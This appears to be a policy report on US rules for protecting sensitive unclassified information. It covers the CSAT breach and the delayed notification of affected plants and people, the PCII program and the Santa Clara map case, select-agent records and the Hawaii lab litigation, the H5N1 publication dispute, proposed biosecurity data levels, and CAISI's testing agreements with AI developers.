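Plants and individuals waited 146 days after CISA took the system offline to be notified of the intrusion. Some may have learned of it earlier from The Record, a cybersecurity news site, whose source identified the two compromised systems in March. CISA would not confirm then which systems they were, and did so publicly only in late June, as The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities* reported. By comparison, the contracting rule that agencies proposed in June 2026 would give companies 72 hours to report unauthorized access to CUI.

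Part of the delay arose because DHS took two months to decide that this was a major incident, and the deadline for telling Congress ran from that decision. CISA also couldn't write to the half million people it had screened, because it had never collected their addresses. Collecting less personal data was a reasonable privacy measure, but it meant that CISA had to ask the plants either to pass on the warning or to provide contact details, and it stressed that both were voluntary. It also posted a notice on its website.

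#### Why strict rules did not help

Nearly all of CVI's rules control who may receive a document and what they may do with it. These rules work on people who can be trained, given an authorized user number, fined or dismissed. The intruders did not request security plans from anyone, so the need-to-know test never applied to them.

For computers, Section 27.400 requires little more than reasonable steps to protect electronic data. CSAT's security depended on ordinary federal standards, and CISA itself had assessed the system against them before authorizing its own use of it. The rule for storing a printed plan in a company safe was more specific than the rule for the thousands of plans CISA stored online.

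CFATS also created an attractive target because the law required plants to report their worst weaknesses, which they could have withheld under a voluntary regime such as PCII. Each new filing made CSAT more valuable to inspectors and attackers alike. According to Easterly, the other compromised system was the CISA Gateway, a later name for the portal that GAO had wanted more firefighters to use. DHS had restricted local access to the data for years, but those restrictions did not protect against an attack on the portal itself.

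DHS played down the loss of the plants' own information by telling Congress that much of what CSAT contained "may be publicly available" elsewhere. This was presumably truer of the chemical lists than of the vulnerability assessments. But if much of the data was already public, the government had been applying its strictest unclassified regime to a lot of material that did not need it.

Keeping less CVI would have reduced the danger more than any further restriction on who could read it. The regulation required DHS to destroy CVI it no longer needed, subject to federal records laws. When the intruders broke in, CFATS had been defunct for six months, but CISA still held filings dating back to 2007. It had some reason to keep them, because it expected Congress to revive the program. GAO asked to review data from the program for its September 2026 report, but CISA no longer kept the data in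 a form that auditors could readily use.

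## Protected Critical Infrastructure Information: voluntary reports from companies

Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) covers security information that the owners of power grids, banks, dams and other vital systems volunteer to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), where CISA now runs the program. CFATS, by contrast, could require a chemical plant to describe its weaknesses. A chemical plant that asks CISA for advice today gets no CVI protection for what it shares, but it could probably get PCII protection if it followed the right procedure. Of the four regimes, PCII is the closest to the voluntary arrangements under which AI developers share test results with government institutes.

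### The bargain of 2002

Private companies own much of the country's critical infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service (2003) describes a commission's finding that these owners were reluctant to share confidential business information, while the government was reluctant to share anything that might expose its intelligence sources or investigations. One proposed remedy was to exempt information about critical infrastructure from FOIA. Agencies could already withhold classified material and confidential commercial information, but a company could not be sure that a memo about a badly guarded pumping station would fall into either category.

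Congress responded with the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, part of the law that created DHS. The Act's text in the U.S. Code (2024) makes several promises to a company that volunteers such information:

- DHS will not release it under FOIA. If DHS shares it with a state or local government, that government may not release it under its own public records law either.
- Nobody may use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent, provided the company submitted it in good faith.
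- Federal employees may not use or disclose it for purposes outside the Act without that consent, except to pursue a crime or to inform Congress or GAO.
- The company does not give up trade secret protection or any other legal privilege by sharing it.

The Act limits use of the information to purposes that include security, analysis, warning and recovery. That limit implies that regulators may not use it, though the Act does not expressly say so. DHS made the bar explicit in Part 29 of title 6 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Under the current text, in eCFR's *Protected Critical Infrastructure Information*, an agency may not use PCII for "collateral regulatory purposes" unless the company and the program's manager both agree in writing. For example, an inspector who reads in a PCII file that a water company's alarms do not work cannot fine the company based on that file.

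The Act creates no private right of action, so a company cannot sue under it if an official breaks one of these promises.

### What counts

To count as critical infrastructure information under the Act, a fact or document must be "not customarily in the public domain" and must concern the security of critical infrastructure or of protected systems. It gives three groups of examples:

- actual, potential or threatened attacks on these systems, whether physical or by computer, that break the law, harm interstate commerce or threaten public health or safety;
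- the systems' ability to resist such attacks, including vulnerability assessments, security tests and risk planning;
- operational problems and solutions, such as repair, recovery and insurance, to the extent that they relate to such attacks.

Critical infrastructure means systems and assets so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. A protected system is anything, including software, that directly or indirectly affects whether a critical facility can function. This definition is broad, but it always requires a vital facility or system that someone might attack, so it may not cover a danger posed by an AI model's answers.

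The information must also be submitted voluntarily, which under the U.S. Code means that the receiving agency did not use a legal power to compel it. The Act excludes material that a company submitted during regulatory proceedings or as a basis for a license or permit. DHS reads this exclusion narrowly, as covering only its own proceedings and permits. A company that had given a safety study to another regulator could therefore volunteer the same study to DHS and get protection for DHS's copy. DHS also treats an application for a DHS security grant as voluntary.

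### From submission to marking

Suppose an electricity company's engineers discover that an intruder could easily disable a substation. However sensitive their report is, the Act protects it only if the company sends it to the PCII Program Office or to a federal employee whom the program's manager has designated to receive submissions.

The report must expressly state that the company is submitting it voluntarily "in expectation of protection from disclosure" under the Act. A company that reports by phone can make this statement aloud, but must then send it in writing with a record of what it said on the call. An authorized person must also sign a certification that identifies the company and declares that the information is not customarily in the public domain.

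Protection begins when the office receives a proper submission, before it checks whether the contents qualify. If the paperwork is defective, the office has thirty days to tell the company, which then has another thirty to correct it. The office must also acknowledge the report within thirty days and give it a tracking number.

The program's manager then decides whether to validate the report by confirming that it meets the legal definition. Part 29 says only that this must happen "as soon as practicable". If the manager is inclined to refuse, the company has thirty days to argue its case and can withdraw the report at any time before the final decision. It can also say whether the office should return the report, destroy it or keep it without protection after a refusal. This option is unusually generous, because agencies normally keep the documents they receive.

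The manager can also declare in advance that a whole type of information is protected. A report of that type needs no individual review as long as it carries the express statement, so a company can know before filing that its report will qualify.

After validation, the office marks the document with a notice that it is exempt from FOIA and that unauthorized release may lead to penalties. DHS's *PCII Protections from Disclosure* (2016) adds that every copy must carry its identification number and that paper copies need a cover sheet. Officials must also mark their own analysis if it quotes the submission or points to the company that submitted it. Only the program office and its designees may apply the mark. This central control should prevent much of the inconsistency GAO found at TSA, though it would be harder to maintain if the office received thousands of documents a week.

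DHS issued this rule in September 2006, and the code records one amendment since, in December 2022. According to the Federal Register (2022), new definitions such as "CISA" and "Director" did not change the rule's substance. CISA also corrected a drafting error that seemed to require two express statements for an electronic submission.

### Access, penalties and loss of status

PCII is available to federal, state, tribal and local government employees and their contractors. DHS's 2016 guidance requires them to have completed training, have homeland security duties and need to know the particular information. Anyone who is not a federal employee must also sign a nondisclosure agreement. Part 29 provides for background checks where practicable, but does not require a security clearance. An official who wanted an outside scientist's advice could share CUI with them, but could normally share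 PCII only if the scientist was working for the government as a contractor on a task that served the Act's purposes.

A state that receives PCII must get the submitter's written consent, through the program office, before sharing the information with anyone not already authorized, except the state's own contractors. The program office can share PCII among federal agencies without this consent. The government may also use PCII to warn an industry or the public, if it conceals the source and any business secrets.

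Of the four regimes, PCII has the harshest penalties for federal employees. An employee who knowingly discloses PCII without legal authority faces up to a year in prison, a fine, or both, and must be fired. These criminal penalties do not apply to contractors or state officials, but the program's manager can bar them from receiving PCII, and a state may prosecute its own employees under state law. The company that submitted a report remains free to publish it.

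Anyone with access who suspects a leak must immediately report it to the program's manager or a designee, who must inform the DHS Inspector General. The company must also be told of a confirmed leak, unless that could hamper an investigation or harm national security. Part 29 does not require CISA to tell the public. A leak could therefore remain known only to officials and the company, so a lack of publicly reported leaks is weak evidence that the safeguards work.

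PCII protection has no expiry date. Once the manager has validated a document, it loses its status only if the company asks in writing, or if the office finds that the information was already customarily public when the company submitted it. A report of a weakness in a substation would stay protected even if the company repaired the substation or a newspaper later described the same weakness. Under the general CUI rules, agencies should lift controls when the reason for them has gone, but under PCII that decision belongs largely to the company.

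### What the government learns elsewhere

The Act protects what a company submits, but federal, state and local agencies and private parties may still obtain the same information independently under any other law and use it as that law allows. For example, an inspector who finds the water company's broken alarms during a routine inspection can act on them even though the company has already described them in a PCII report.

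A company also cannot satisfy a legal duty to report by filing with the PCII program. GAO's *Information Sharing* (2006) gives the example of emissions data that the Clean Air Act requires a plant to submit. The plant must still send those data to the environmental regulator, and the 2002 Act does not protect the regulator's copy.

The two sources may be hard to separate in practice. Part 29 forbids even indirect use of PCII for collateral regulatory purposes. If a regulator reads a PCII report and sends an inspector to look at the alarms the next day, the company could argue that the inspection depended on the report. To avoid this argument, an agency would have to keep the staff who read PCII reports apart from its inspectors, or be able to show that it had already planned the inspection.

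Congress added a protection for whistleblowers in 2012, but it applies only to independently obtained information. A federal employee who gave a reporter the PCII document itself would probably have a weaker defense than the air marshal Robert MacLean had, because the 2002 Act itself bans the disclosure and sets a prison term for it. The employee could still take the document to the DHS Inspector General, or to Congress if they notified CISA in writing at the same time.

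### GAO's 2006 review

The program began accepting submissions in February 2004. By January 2006 it had received 289, of which it had validated 266 and rejected 14. One company had withdrawn its submission, and eight others were awaiting a decision. The program office had distributed about 4,000 brochures and over 2,300 fact sheets.

About 750 people had completed the training, most of them at DHS. Outside DHS, only Maryland and a food safety center at the Food and Drug Administration had finished the accreditation needed to store PCII. DHS had not yet issued a public warning based on PCII.

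GAO found several reasons why companies held back information. They feared that the government might release it by accident, protect it poorly, or use it against them in later legal or regulatory action. The Act addressed all three concerns, but no court had yet tested its protections. DHS had missed three deadlines in 2005 for a final rule and was still using an interim one. Companies also could not control which federal agencies saw a submission, and they had to send it directly to DHS even if they had dealt with another agency for years. For example, a weapons manufacturer could not get PCII protection for a report by submitting it to the Defense Department.

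DHS had also not specified which vulnerabilities in each industry, or which dependencies between industries, it needed to know about. It had not worked comprehensively with other agencies to find out what they needed either. The program's manager said that companies would not know what to submit until those agencies decided what they needed. Another DHS official said the department would find it hard to decide how to use the information until companies submitted more of it.

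DHS's intelligence analysts had little use for PCII because they focused on immediate threats, while PCII mostly described weaknesses. The National Security Agency used one submission in research on a computer incident, but an official there said the submission had not changed the research's conclusions. Companies saw little benefit to justify the risk of submitting information. They had hoped for better threat analysis and help with vulnerability studies that small firms could not afford.

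GAO made four recommendations, and DHS agreed with its findings. GAO later closed all four as implemented.

| What GAO recommended | What DHS did |
|---|---|
| Set a deadline for sending the final rule to other agencies for review | Issued the final rule on September 1, 2006 |
| Tell companies what the government needs and how it will use it | Put answers to frequently asked questions on its website |
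| Consider letting companies control who sees a submission, or submit it through other agencies | Let designated officials at other agencies receive submissions, and allowed automatic protection for chosen types of information |
| Encourage more users, for example by letting states share with one another | Let states share with other authorized recipients, and accredited Arizona, California and Massachusetts as well as Maryland |

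Some of these responses, such as a list of frequently asked questions, did little to address the complaint that agencies had not worked out what they needed to know. Companies also remained worried about who would see their submissions, because Part 29 still gives them no general right to decide which federal agencies do. GAO could fairly close its recommendation on this point because it had asked DHS only to determine whether such control would help.

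Congress later protected cyber threat information separately, in a 2015 information-sharing law. In 2023 GAO asked 14 federal agencies and seven other bodies about obstacles to sharing this information, and nine of the 21 named limited voluntary sharing. The review covered many programs and did not measure PCII specifically, but it suggests that legal protection alone had not persuaded companies to share information.

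### The Santa Clara map

In the best-known court case about PCII, *County of Santa Clara v. Superior Court of Santa Clara County* (McAdams, 2009), a county already had a document and wanted to keep it from the public. McAdams wrote the opinion for a three-judge state appeals court.

Santa Clara County, California, had a digital map that combined property boundaries, streets, buildings, aerial photographs and tax assessors' data. In June 2006 the California First Amendment Coalition, which campaigns for open government, requested a copy under the state's public records law. The county refused. It had been selling the map under nondisclosure agreements, and the coalition calculated from the county's price list that the property data alone would cost about $250,000.

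The coalition sued in October 2006. In January 2007 the county told the trial court that it was submitting the map to California's homeland security office as critical infrastructure information. It later argued that DHS had validated the map as PCII, and that federal law therefore overrode the state's records law and prohibited release.

The appeals court did not need to decide whether federal law overrode state law, because it found that the federal ban did not apply to the county. The Act bars the release of PCII under state law "if provided to" a state or local government, but Santa Clara County had provided the map to DHS, not received it from DHS. The judges found the same distinction throughout Part 29, which imposes duties on governments "receiving" PCII. McAdams concluded that "in the hands of the submitter, the nature of the information remains unchanged".

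The county called this distinction artificial, since the map was equally sensitive in either place. One sentence in Part 29 gave the county's reading some support, because it exempts PCII from state disclosure laws without mentioning who holds it. But state and local governments may use PCII only to protect infrastructure or to pursue crimes, so if the county's own map had become PCII, the county could no longer have used it for property taxes or sold copies.

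The county then had to rely on state law, which allowed it to withhold the map only if the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighed the interest in disclosure. It argued that terrorists could use the map to find weak points in the Hetch Hetchy water pipelines. The coalition's expert answered that the map showed the strips of land above the pipes, not the pipes themselves, and that people could find those strips from other sources. The trial judge also noted that the county had already sold the map to 18 buyers, three of them private, which suggested that security mattered less than the county claimed. The judge asked why the assessed value of a family home should become secret just because the county had submitted it along with the water lines.

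The appeals court agreed that the county had to release the map and sent the case back only to settle how much it could charge for the copy. According to *Santa Clara County Releases Its Geodata* (2009), the coalition received the data that September, after three years of litigation.

DHS said in 2016 that nobody had successfully challenged the PCII protections in court, and that state courts had discussed them only as a secondary issue. The Santa Clara decision is consistent with the first claim, since it left the protections intact and held that they did not apply to the submitter's own copy. But the protections were more than a secondary issue in that case, because federal protection was the county's first argument and the court discussed it at length.

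The ruling binds only California courts, and public records laws generally do not apply to a private company's files as they do to a county's. Under the court's reasoning, though, a validated submission to DHS would be protected only in the government's hands, whoever filed it, and the submitter's original would keep whatever legal status it had before.

### Does the ban shelter known hazards?

The obvious criticism of the bargain is that a company can make it harder for the government to act on a danger by reporting it, and still say truthfully that it has informed the authorities. DHS can urge the electricity company to repair its substation, and can warn other companies without naming this one. But an agency that can order the repair can't base the order on the PCII report, the neighbors can't get the report through FOIA, and people harmed by a blackout can't use it in a lawsuit.

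Supporters of the ban argue that without it, companies would not write these reports, or at least would not share them. Regulators cannot act on hazards they don't know about, so they lose nothing under the ban, supporters say, while DHS gains a chance to warn others. The exception for independently obtained information is meant to limit the ban to information that regulators would not otherwise have had. In a footnote to the Santa Clara opinion, McAdams quotes the legal scholar Bagley, who wrote in 2006 that firms cannot use DHS as a "black hole" for information that would otherwise have come to light.

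GAO's review contains some evidence that the Act's protection encourages sharing. DHS's cybersecurity staff said that without it, infrastructure owners would not have given them a piece of information that proved important to an investigation. Officials from one state refused to share information with the Federal Emergency Management Agency until the agency could protect it. That information later contributed to advice on dam security. These are only two examples, and both come from officials who benefited from the sharing. The small number of submissions also suggests that many companies withheld information despite the Act's protection.

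Bagley's reassurance applies better to regulators than to people who sue. The Act forbids litigants to use PCII "directly", and Part 29 defines direct use to include using the drafts and copies a company keeps, whether at trial or in pretrial discovery. On that definition, a person injured in an accident could not use the company's own copy of a risk assessment it had filed with DHS, although they could try to prove the same facts through witnesses or other documents. This is in tension with the Santa Clara court's view that filing a document leaves the submitter's copy unchanged. That case concerned public records, not evidence in a damages suit, so the court did not have to address the point.

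The requirement of good faith does little to prevent abuse, because it does not depend on the company's motive. Part 29 defines a good-faith submission as one that could reasonably meet the definition of critical infrastructure information, and treats validation as conclusive proof of good faith. A company could therefore meet the requirement even if it filed an embarrassing report mainly to keep it out of court. The ban's one firm limit is that prosecutors may use PCII in a criminal case.

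The harm from the ban probably depends on what else the government can find out. A regulator that inspects power stations every year, and can demand their records, loses little when it has to ignore a voluntary report. The reply to the critics is strongest where no agency has such powers, because the government would otherwise learn nothing. But the carve-out then helps very little, and officials may know about a serious hazard but have no lawful way to make the company fix it.

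## Biological information already restricted without classification

The four regimes cover little knowledge about dangerous pathogens, but other US laws and policies address it. For most federally funded university science, the government must either classify a result or leave it open. Congress has made a narrow exception for records about who holds dangerous pathogens. In 2011 and 2012 a federal advisory board wanted to go further by withholding the methods of two bird flu papers from the public while sharing them with scientists who needed them.

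### Classified or open

The rule for university science comes from National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Ronald Reagan signed in September 1985. His administration feared that the Soviet Union and its allies were acquiring American technology for military use, partly from universities. The directive, titled *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (White House, 1985), cites a 1982 National Academy of Sciences study. The study found that a significant amount of technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that little of it had come through universities and open scientific communication.

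The directive covers "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. It applies to federally funded work at colleges, universities and laboratories. If national security requires control over the results, the government is to use classification. Agencies should decide whether to classify before they award a grant, and review their grants periodically afterwards. They may not restrict the conduct or reporting of unclassified research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

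This leaves little room for a label between unrestricted and classified. Suppose a virologist funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) gets a result that worries NIH but does not justify classification. NIH can ask the virologist to leave something out of the paper, but under the directive it can't require this unless a statute allows it to. A presidential memorandum is not a statute, so if the White House used one to create a CUI category for AI and biological weapons, agencies could not use that category to restrict federally funded university research without contradicting the directive. A president could amend or revoke the directive, since it is a policy and not a law.

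A practical advantage of the all-or-nothing rule is that classification is burdensome enough to give agencies some reason to use it sparingly. They would probably restrict research much more freely with a label that was easier to apply, as they did with "for official use only".

The directive doesn't cover proprietary research or industrial product development, so it doesn't apply to an AI developer's private tests of its own model. It would probably apply to a federally funded university study of the same model.

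Scientists welcomed the directive but were suspicious of it. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that the text and the memorandum circulated with it contained a loophole. The directive's exception for statutes has mattered because it leaves room for export controls and the law on dangerous pathogens.

### Records about who holds dangerous pathogens

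In September 2001 somebody mailed anthrax spores to news organizations and congressional offices, killing five people and making seventeen others ill. Congress responded in 2002 with a law that tightened control of the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents. Laboratories must register with the government to possess, use or transfer them, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) keeps a national database of who holds which agents. HHS's Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) inspects registered laboratories.

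The law's rules on disclosure are in section 262a(h) of the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*. Federal agencies may not release five kinds of record under FOIA:

- registration and transfer documents, and information taken from them that shows which laboratory holds which agent, or where;
- the national database, and other compilations that reveal details of particular sites;
- any part of a record that discloses the security measures at a particular site;
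- notices that an agent has escaped or that somebody has lost or stolen it;
- any part of an inspection report that identifies a laboratory, its location or its agents, if the agency determines that disclosure would endanger public health or safety.

The protection applies to HHS and the Departments of Justice, Agriculture and Transportation, and to any other federal agency that receives the information from one of them. If HHS sent a registration file to the Department of Energy for a second opinion, Energy could not release it under FOIA either, whereas a CUI mark alone would not prevent the release.

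Agencies can't use the section to withhold anything from Congress, and it does not protect general security policies or summary statistics. It binds only federal agencies, so a laboratory may tell the public what it holds. The section contains no penalty for leaks. Breaking the select-agent regulations can bring fines of up to $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for an institution, but those regulations mainly govern the pathogens themselves.

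All five kinds of record concern where dangerous material is, what has happened to it and how its holders guard it. A scientific paper's methods section would not qualify, no matter how dangerous the methods, and neither would an AI model's explanation of them.

### The Hawaii inspection report

In 2014 the press reported that CDC had found "widespread regulatory noncompliance" at a University of Hawaii laboratory registered to handle select agents. The Civil Beat Law Center for the Public Interest, a local watchdog group, asked CDC for copies of the inspection report and a letter demanding that the university show why it should keep its registration. CDC withheld both documents in full.

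The group sued in 2016. The federal appeals court's opinion, *Civil Beat Law Ctr. v. CDC* (Berzon, 2019), describes what followed. Soon after the lawsuit began, CDC released copies with the violations, the inspectors' names and every reference to the university blacked out, although the university's website gave the laboratory's location and listed the agents its researchers studied. The trial judge upheld nearly all of these redactions. During the appeal, CDC discovered that it had already released the letter to another requester in 2015 with the violations visible. It then gave the law center the same information, so the appeals court never ruled on whether CDC could have withheld it.

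The court did rule on the university's name and location. CDC argued, in effect, that identifying a registered laboratory always endangers the public. Berzon rejected this because the House of Representatives had first passed a flat ban on identifying laboratories, and Congress had then replaced it with a requirement that the agency determine whether disclosure would be dangerous. CDC therefore had to give specific reasons in each case. One of its sworn statements gave only a single sentence to justify withholding facts that were already widely known.

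At the hearing, CDC's lawyer suggested that the agency might be able to identify laboratories that passed their inspections. Berzon thought this was backwards. Someone who wanted to steal a pathogen would be interested in any laboratory that held it, but the public has the most reason to see a report when a laboratory fails its inspection.

The court did let CDC withhold the inspectors' names to protect their privacy. It sent the dispute over identity and location back to the trial court because some details, such as the rooms where the university kept the agents, might still be dangerous to release. Civil Beat's *Court Rejects Feds' Withholding of Info in UH Biolab Inspection Report* (2019) called the ruling the first on this exemption. (Civil Beat's publisher had funded the creation of the law center.) The university had completed an improvement program and kept its authorization.

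CDC also runs its own laboratories, so it sometimes decides what the public may learn about its own mistakes, much as TSA does with SSI. In May 2016, after a FOIA request from USA Today, CDC admitted for the first time that its laboratories had been cited for serious biosecurity violations six times since 2003 and that one had been suspended, according to *Bioterror Scan for May 11, 2016* (2016) from CIDRAP, an infectious disease research center at the University of Minnesota. USA Today waited nearly two years for other records on laboratory accidents. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *CDC Keeps Secret Its Mishaps With Deadly Germs* (2017) quotes the newspaper's finding that CDC had blacked out the names of the pathogens and often the whole description of an accident. But staff had redacted the same words inconsistently across the emails, so readers could sometimes work out how serious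 an accident was.

Regulators have tried publishing totals instead. According to the South China Morning Post, their first public report gave figures for accidents and suspended permits but withheld the names of the laboratories. The public can use these figures to judge the system as a whole, but not any particular laboratory. Redactions have continued since the Hawaii ruling. Judicial Watch, a conservative advocacy group, received 25 pages of redacted records in response to a request it made in January 2022.

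### Two papers on bird flu

In the fall of 2011 the government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review two papers already submitted to journals. The board is a panel of outside experts who advise on "dual-use" research, which could do harm as well as good. According to NIH's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication*, the papers identified genetic changes that let H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin led one team, and Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam led the other.

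According to Keim's *The NSABB Recommendations* (2012), the board recommended leaving enough detail out of the papers to prevent other people from repeating the work. Health officials and flu researchers might need those details to recognize a dangerous strain, so the board also wanted the government to create a way to share them with people who had a legitimate need.

NSABB could only advise, and the government had little more power to restrict the papers. NIH had funded the research, so the 1985 directive applied, and nobody had classified the papers. Any redaction therefore depended on the authors and journals cooperating.

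#### The missing channel

FOIA would have been an obstacle to a controlled channel for the full papers. If NIH had stored the withheld methods and sent them to approved readers, its copy would have been an agency record that anyone could request. The select-agent law did not protect experimental methods. The researchers were academics who had meant to publish everything, so they would have struggled to argue that their methods were confidential commercial information. The only remaining option was classification, which would have excluded most of the readers the channel was for.

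Export controls raised a different problem, because they made it legally simpler to publish a whole paper than part of one. The US Export Administration Regulations and International Traffic in Arms Regulations restrict the sharing of certain technical information with foreigners. Both exclude fundamental research, but the Congressional Research Service's summary of *Publication and National Security Concerns* notes that researchers can lose this exclusion if their work undergoes prepublication review. A government review meant to decide which passages to withhold could therefore have turned an ordinary paper into controlled technology. Its authors might then have needed a license to send the missing passages to foreign laboratories, including those in countries where H5N1 was infecting poultry and people. AI companies face a similar problem with their foreign employees.

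An international body such as the World Health Organization (WHO) could have run the channel outside FOIA, but someone would still have had to decide who qualified, check their identities and respond to leaks. Helping with worldwide surveillance would also have required so many readers that the list would have been hard to police.

#### The decision to publish

WHO advised full publication of both papers in February 2012. The board met again on March 29 and 30 to consider revised versions. It unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and voted 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's in full after some scientific clarifications, according to NIH.

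CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reports that the board changed its recommendation because members thought the revised papers did not appear to give anyone information that would immediately enable misuse on a scale that threatened public health. Members also cited new evidence that knowing about specific mutations might improve international surveillance, but did not say what the evidence was. Finally, they argued that preparing for a flu pandemic depends on countries sharing information freely.

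It is hard to know how much the lack of a channel influenced the vote. The board's stated reasons concern risks and benefits, and the papers had changed since the first review. But without a channel, the choice was between publishing the details and withholding them from most of the people who could use them to protect the public. The board clearly still wanted another option. CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* quotes its advice that the government "should expeditiously develop a mechanism to provide controlled access to sensitive scientific information". Michael Osterholm, a board member who also directed CIDRAP, complained in a letter that the recommendations "just kicked the can down the road to the next manuscript".

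The Secretary of HHS accepted the board's recommendations in April, and *Nature* and *Science* published the papers over the next two months. The government had issued a policy for overseeing dual-use research of concern on the first day of the board's March meeting. Such policies are meant to identify dangerous projects before there is a finished paper to debate.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

More recent proposals would set up intermediate tiers in advance. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose five Biosecurity Data Levels for data used to train biological AI models. They cite early evidence that two such models performed worse on virus-related tasks when their developers excluded certain viral data from training. If a model's danger comes from such data, controlling the data might prevent it, whereas the Frontier Model Forum's tiers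 apply to test results after a model is built.

| Level | Data covered | Who could use the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Anyone |
| 1 | General data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Users with managed access, whose activity the provider logs |
| 2 | Data on traits such as host range, for viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with accredited identities |
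| 3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility, for viruses likely to infect humans | Users with approval for a particular use, normally in a secure computing environment |
| 4 | Data on variants more dangerous than known natural strains, from virus families that could cause human pandemics | Users who have passed screening in advance, in a secure computing environment |

In the secure environments, researchers would bring their software to the data instead of downloading it. Reviewers would check results before they left the environment, and could stop a researcher from taking away a model trained on the most hazardous material. Health researchers already study patient records this way, for example through OpenSAFELY in England. Training a large AI model in such an environment would need much more computing power, so Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to help pay for it.

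The levels would apply only to newly created data. Congress would set up an independent Pathogen Data Board of experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics to write the rules. The scientist in charge of a project would assign a level before collecting any data, and an institutional or regional committee would review that choice by a guaranteed deadline. The Board would review the most worrying projects itself, and scientists could appeal to a separate body. The deadlines and appeals respond to problems with NIH's committees on access to human genetic data, which can take months to decide and whose rulings are difficult or impossible to appeal.

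The rules would cover privately funded scientists as well as NIH grantees. For federally funded research, an act of Congress would satisfy the exception in the 1985 directive. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest that NIH could issue its own version if Congress is slow. This option looks harder to defend, because NIH would be restricting unclassified research without a new statute, which the directive seems to forbid. Congress would also need to write a FOIA exemption if a federal agency held the data.

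Some objections are scientific. The levels are based on the assumption that a model needs detailed measurements of what a virus does to learn dangerous skills, but some models already predict viral fitness from genetic sequences alone. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would have to revise the scheme if models can learn enough from sequences. They present the levels as hypotheses that need testing.

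A critic could also object that too much is already public. *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) searched 52,713 biology preprints for terms linked to dangerous research and found them in 2,361. An AI model then scored the titles and abstracts of the 1,000 most recent matches and flagged 232 for possible dual-use content or related concerns. If those 1,000 are typical of the 2,361, about 1% of all the preprints would be flagged. The study did not measure whether any of them would help an attacker, and the model's scores varied too much between runs to support firm conclusions. Still, a figure this low fits the claim that the government could leave nearly all biology unrestricted. The paper favors open summaries with controlled access to high-risk methods, which is close to what NSABB first wanted in 2011.

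Supporters of open science have a stronger argument about outbreaks, when delays in sharing data can lead to deaths. The proposal would address this by lifting the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. It deals less well with other countries, where a laboratory could publish the same kind of data without restriction. Bloomfield and colleagues say only that the scheme will fail in the long run unless all the major research nations adopt similar rules.

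### RAND's framework for disclosure decisions

RAND, a nonprofit research organization, has written disclosure rules for its own staff. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra et al., 2025) describes a process for RAND's Meselson Center, which studies biological threats and emerging technologies. The process covers policy and AI research as well as work on particular pathogens, and other institutions could adapt it.

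Researchers fill in a short form before a project begins and a longer one within eight weeks of its start, or by its midpoint if that comes sooner. They repeat both at the end, in case the project has produced something unexpected. They score the likelihood of misuse and the severity of the consequences from 1 to 5, and a grid converts the two scores into a risk group. Each group has a recommended response:

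- **Low risk:** continue without restrictions.
- **Intermediate risk:** publish without the hazardous parts, such as methods or sensitive datasets.
- **High risk:** publish nothing and share the results only with selected people who need to know.
- **Critical risk:** do not do the research.

For example, a study that scored 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequences would fall into the intermediate group. The center's leaders start from these scores but also consider the benefits of publication before making the final decision. In difficult cases they can consult a review board that includes outside experts, but they do not have to follow its advice.

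Atanda and colleagues warn that the grid works badly for unlikely catastrophes because it can put a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance in the same box. For those cases, they recommend estimating the expected harm more directly. The grid's weakness is serious in biosecurity, where the worst outcomes are usually the least likely.

Self-regulation is the other weakness. Bloomfield and colleagues, two of whom also work at RAND or its European arm, argue that a neutral body should enforce rules on pathogen data because institutions may not be objective about the risks of their own research. Atanda and colleagues accept that self-governance can fall short, but they criticize official review as slow, opaque and limited to federally funded work. They also cite a criticism that the government has rarely consulted NSABB on complex experiments and that the board stopped giving such advice after the H5N1 dispute.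 An internal process can at least reach a decision before the results are due for publication.

RAND's high-risk category closely resembles the channel that NSABB wanted, and RAND can create it without new legislation because it controls its own unpublished reports. RAND has less control when one of the selected readers is a federal agency. One of the experts RAND consulted warned that it is very difficult to control the further spread of information once the government has it, even on a need-to-know basis.

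## How US records of AI model testing are protected in 2026

The US government tests advanced AI models mostly through voluntary arrangements with the companies that build them. The rules for keeping the results confidential are in agreements and a framework that the public has not seen, and in older laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. Several of the newest arrangements concern hacking, and it is unclear whether they cover biology.

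### The Commerce Department's testing agreements

CAISI, a testing center in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has had agreements with AI developers since August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum that gave the institute access to their major new models before and after release. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart in suggesting safety improvements to both companies.

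Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements with NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in May 2026. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with fewer safeguards or none, so that testers can see what the model itself can do. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and a task force of experts from across government gives feedback. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments.

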